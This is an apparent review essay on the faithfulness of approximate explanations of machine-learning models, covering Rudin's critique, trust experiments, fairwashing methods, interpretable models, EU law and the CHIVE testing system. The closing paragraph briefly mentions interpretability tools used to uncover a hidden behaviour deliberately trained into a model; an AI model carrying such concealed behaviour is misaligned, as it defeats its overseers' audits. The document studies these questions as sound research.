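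How often the score ranks circuits wrongly, and by how much, depends heavily on the intervention. In Geng and colleagues' controlled tests on a task that involves comparing years, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In those pairs, the worse circuit was behind by an average of 1.2 percentage points with values from other prompts and 25.5 points with zeros. Some of the reversals with values from other prompts could be chance, since each score came from just 100 prompts. The measure of which circuit is better counts matching answers while part of the model is switched off, so a circuit that does well on it could still use a different mechanism from the intact model.

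## Whether an approximate explanation can support trust

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that approximate explanations can't justify relying on an opaque model for decisions that may seriously harm someone, such as those about parole, bail or medical treatment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People rely on an opaque model because they find its explanation convincing.
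2. An approximate explanation is wrong about the model in some cases.
3. Users can't tell which cases those are.
4. The explanation therefore can't justify relying on the model when a mistake would be serious.

Rudin holds that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. This applies to the usual result of extraction from a complex network, which is a short description that gives an answer for every input. It does not apply to exact trees that are too long to read, or to sound rules, which can be short and are never wrong but leave some inputs without an answer.

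As Rudin points out, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. The error rate can be much higher for some people. The loan rule with 93.75% fidelity refuses one in five of the applicants the network accepts.

### What people base their trust on

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested how much explanations affect trust. They recruited 327 people to judge whether tweets were offensive, and 286 gave valid answers. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again with a classifier's answers on the screen.

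The classifiers were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants also saw four highlighted words per tweet as an explanation. Faithful highlights marked the words that mattered most to the classifier, which gave the same answer from those words alone at least 97% of the time. Other participants saw randomly chosen words or no highlights. The average trust scores from a questionnaire were:

| Classifier accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
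|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanation did, and none of the explanations raised the trust people reported. But people's behaviour didn't always match their reports. When the 97% accurate classifier was wrong and participants had been right, they switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. These rates come from few decisions, since that classifier made very few mistakes and only about 32 people saw each version. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous.

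Most people can tell for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, which probably explains why participants didn't trust the 3% classifier. A judge deciding on bail can't check a prediction this way, because the outcome may take months to appear and nobody learns what a defendant who stayed in jail would have done.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this kind of decision. They asked 47 law students which facts a bail model should and should not use. Race and gender were the clear choices for exclusion, while previous time in jail and missed court dates were the most wanted. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It was a readable set of rules, so they could show it to some participants directly. They also produced three explanations of it. In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and was asked whether they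 would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

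All three explanations had high fidelity, but trust depended almost entirely on whether race and gender appeared in them. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 9% and 88%.

The students had little information beyond what they were shown, so we can't tell from the study how much an explanation matters when people also have other evidence. Together, the two experiments suggest that Rudin's account of why people rely on models holds mainly when people can't check the answers themselves, which is common in high-stakes decisions.

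### How high fidelity can hide an unfair model

A misleading explanation can have high fidelity if the permitted inputs reveal the forbidden ones, as a postcode can reveal race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a bound on how often such an explanation disagrees with the model:

disagreement ≤ L + 2r + a

Here L is the disagreement between the model and its best unrestricted explanation, and r is the disagreement between the model and the best substitute that avoids the forbidden inputs. The term a is the extra disagreement from also avoiding those inputs when explaining the substitute. Suppose race is the forbidden input, L and r are both 1%, and a is 0.5%. Then some explanation that never mentions race has at least 96.5% fidelity to a model that uses it.

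An approximation can also make a model look worse than it is. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. A linear model could give weight to race only because doing so compensates for a curve that it can't represent.

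Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could produce flattering explanations deliberately. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and β sets its weight. The program returns many rule lists, and the company can choose among them.

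For a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, this difference was 13 percentage points between men and women. For one rule list it was 5.8 points, and the list still agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the model but the least important to the rule list. For a model that predicts reoffending, the difference between racial groups was 17 points. For another rule list it was 8 points, but that list agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people.

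The 90.8% figure is less impressive because about three quarters of the people in the income data earn $50,000 or less. A rule that predicted a low income for everyone would usually match the model's predictions and would be perfectly fair by this measure.

This kind of deception is possible even when fidelity is very high, because the errors can be concentrated in one group. Suppose a rule has 98% fidelity and all its errors concern a group that makes up a fifth of applicants. The rule is then wrong for 10% of that group, which is enough to change the group's apparent acceptance rate by 10 points.

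Errors can also be uneven across groups without anyone intending it. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared fidelity between groups for four explanation methods and two types of opaque model. The data covered income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Training the explanations to serve all groups well reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them.

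Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how such errors distort the apparent fairness of a model. For explanations that accept or refuse people, the result is:

gap in the explanation − gap in the model = average error in group 1 − average error in group 2

An error counts as +1 if the explanation accepts someone the model refuses, and −1 if it refuses someone the model accepts. Fidelity ignores this sign, so an explanation can be equally faithful for two groups and still misstate the gap between their acceptance rates. If its only errors are wrongly accepting 5% of one group and wrongly refusing 5% of the other, its fidelity is 95% for both, but its gap differs from the model's by 10 percentage points.

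Later work suggests that misleading explanations are hard to detect. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that a rule list's fidelity fell slightly for people outside the group it was fitted to, which might have helped to expose it. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that misleading explanations can also justify later unfair decisions and can be transferred to other models. They propose measuring the risk by how widely unfairness varies among high-fidelity explanations.

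Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that observational data can't establish whether an explanation is fair without causal assumptions. An auditor who can query the model is in a better position than one who has only its past decisions, because the auditor can change one input and see whether the answer changes.

### Checking one decision at a time

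In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) reply directly to Rudin. They argue that measuring a surrogate's fidelity can show whether it is "faithful enough" for a given use. People can also check whether the surrogate agrees with the network on an important decision before using it to explain that decision.

Their own example shows how hard it is to judge whether a surrogate is faithful enough. They fitted linear surrogates to a network that assigns medical codes to hospital discharge summaries, choosing from 8,922 codes. The surrogates ranked the codes much better than they reproduced the network's yes-or-no decisions. On new summaries, their scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's, but the F1 score for matching its decisions was only 0.42, where 1 would mean identical codes. The surrogates' scores weren't scaled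 as probabilities, which may partly explain the low F1 score.

An explanation can also match the network's decision but give the wrong reason for it, and checking for agreement won't reveal this. For example, the loan network and the rule "accept if x1 is at least 0.75" both refuse an applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5. Under the rule, only a higher x1 could change the decision, but the network would also accept the applicant if x2 fell to 0.

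Rudin's claim that users can't tell where an explanation fails depends on who the users are. A lender or a regulator with access to the network can check individual decisions and test what happens when the inputs change. Applicants usually can't do either.

Approximate explanations are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She accepts that even an approximate explanation would have revealed this. Once an explanation suggests a fault, researchers can confirm it on the network itself. But if an explanation shows no fault, the network may still have one that the explanation left out.

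### When a simplification is harmless

Some philosophers reply that science depends on useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact, although they do. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions barely affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature, so ignoring them makes the important factors clearer. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher argued that methods such as LIME similarly leave out details of a model to highlight the inputs that made a difference to its output.

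Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone isn't a reason to reject an explanation, but asks whether current methods meet the standards that make idealisations useful in science. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution did not meet those standards. To save computation, it assumed that pollution from roads spread only 5 km, while pollution from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms.

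On the view of idealisation that Sullivan uses, a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan considers three ways to test this:

- The explanation gives the same answer as the model for every input. This is decision equivalence.
- Removing the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged.
- The explanation passes one of these tests with a probability above some threshold. Applied to matching answers, this is a minimum level of fidelity.

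Sullivan suggests that even a probability of 0.8 may be too low to show what caused a decision, though a probabilistic test could be enough to find bugs. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests the removal of inputs, but the solver checks by Ignatiev and colleagues are close to one. Most explanations from LIME, Anchors and SHAP failed these checks on four of the five datasets.

Users also need to know where a simplification stops working. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, but most people who receive an automated decision have no comparable knowledge of the model. Adding such limits to the approximate loan rule gives the two sound rules described earlier. But finding and proving the limits requires the same kind of analysis as exact methods, so the comparison with science doesn't justify trusting an explanation whose limits nobody knows.

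The answer may also depend on what kind of understanding people need. Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that approximate models are the best way to gain objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that, although explanations added after training can give some understanding of this kind, they cannot show why the model behaves as it does. Objectual understanding may be enough for a researcher looking for broad patterns, but someone refused a loan usually wants to know why they were refused.

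Supporters of approximation can also point out that an exact description may be too long to read, but people can still use it by having a program answer questions about it, as with compiled circuits. For example, a solver might prove that changing an applicant's gender never changes the decision. The user then only has to understand the question and the answer, and trust the solver. This works only if the network is small enough for the solver and someone thinks to ask the right question.

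### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin's alternative is to train a model that people can read in the first place. One example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if any of these conditions holds:

- The defendant is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The defendant has more than three previous offences.

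On data from Broward County in Florida, these short rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin notes that a more complex model leaves more room for data entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. The rules aren't necessarily fair, since they treat young men differently from young women, but anyone can see this and object to it.

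The rules came from CORELS, the program for finding optimal rule lists. It minimises the training error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces that rate by at least one percentage point. The search is very hard in the worst case, but it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing time and expert effort to build, and that companies have little incentive to sell a model that anyone could copy. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

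Rudin reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model. Her experience is in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, where the data often consist of meaningful facts such as age or debt. Images and text are harder, because a single pixel or word means little by itself.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to language. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, has a module just before the output layer that represents the text using more than 33,000 labelled concepts and additional unlabelled features. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of the contributions from these concepts and features, so users can see how much a concept raised or lowered the score, and can strengthen or weaken that concept.

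The exact sum covers only the last step, so it doesn't show how the earlier layers computed which concepts were present. Some of the score also comes from unlabeled parts of the model. Steerling-8B is therefore much less transparent than a rule list that a person can check from start to finish.

The concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters. On standard tests, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because some of the gap presumably comes from the shorter training. Experiments with and without the concept module are better evidence. They showed a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale over a thousandfold range of computing power. However, the developers tested their own model, and 8 billion parameters is small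 for a language model in 2026. The results suggest that a model can be made partly interpretable with little loss in performance, but they don't show that the same is true of the most capable models.

### What European law requires of an explanation

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment.

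The court ruled that people are entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

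A complex network's exact formula or decision tree alone would therefore not be enough. The ruling sets no minimum fidelity, but it requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, so a loose approximation is risky. If a lender told the applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5 that x2 had played no part in the refusal, it would be describing a procedure it had not used.

A statement about how different data would have changed the result can be both short and exact. The lender could tell this applicant that the network would have accepted them if x2 had been 0, and anyone with access to the network could check this. But the network would also have accepted them if x1 had been 0.8 or x2 had been 1. All three statements are true, so the lender can still mislead the applicant by choosing which to mention. Sullivan makes a similar point about such explanations, which have to select a few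 possible changes from many.

### Testing explanations by experiment

Researchers who study large language models often cannot independently check an explanation of a model's behaviour, because nobody knows the true cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, propose judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

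1. Run a language model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts.
2. Use another model to read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Use a separate judge to assess whether the results support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. It gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and when CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake. It doesn't show which internal steps produced it, and CHIVE makes no claim about them.

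Experiments like this can catch errors that ordinary fidelity tests miss, such as an explanation that names the wrong one of two correlated inputs. But someone has to think of the right edit, so the method may miss an unexpected cause.

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to test three interpretability tools: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An AI agent with access to the original conversation, and in some tests to one of the tools, had to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two main target models and for agents based on three different AI models.

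The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions from natural language autoencoders included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The tools could only read the model's activations in this test, so the results don't apply to methods that alter them. A tool could also reveal something useful about a model without helping to predict the effect of an edit.

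In earlier tests, the same kinds of tools had helped an agent find a hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. That success is an important reason to trust the tools, but it did not carry over to behaviour that arose naturally. The tools matter most when an experiment would be too dangerous or impractical, and in those cases nobody can confirm that their explanations are right.
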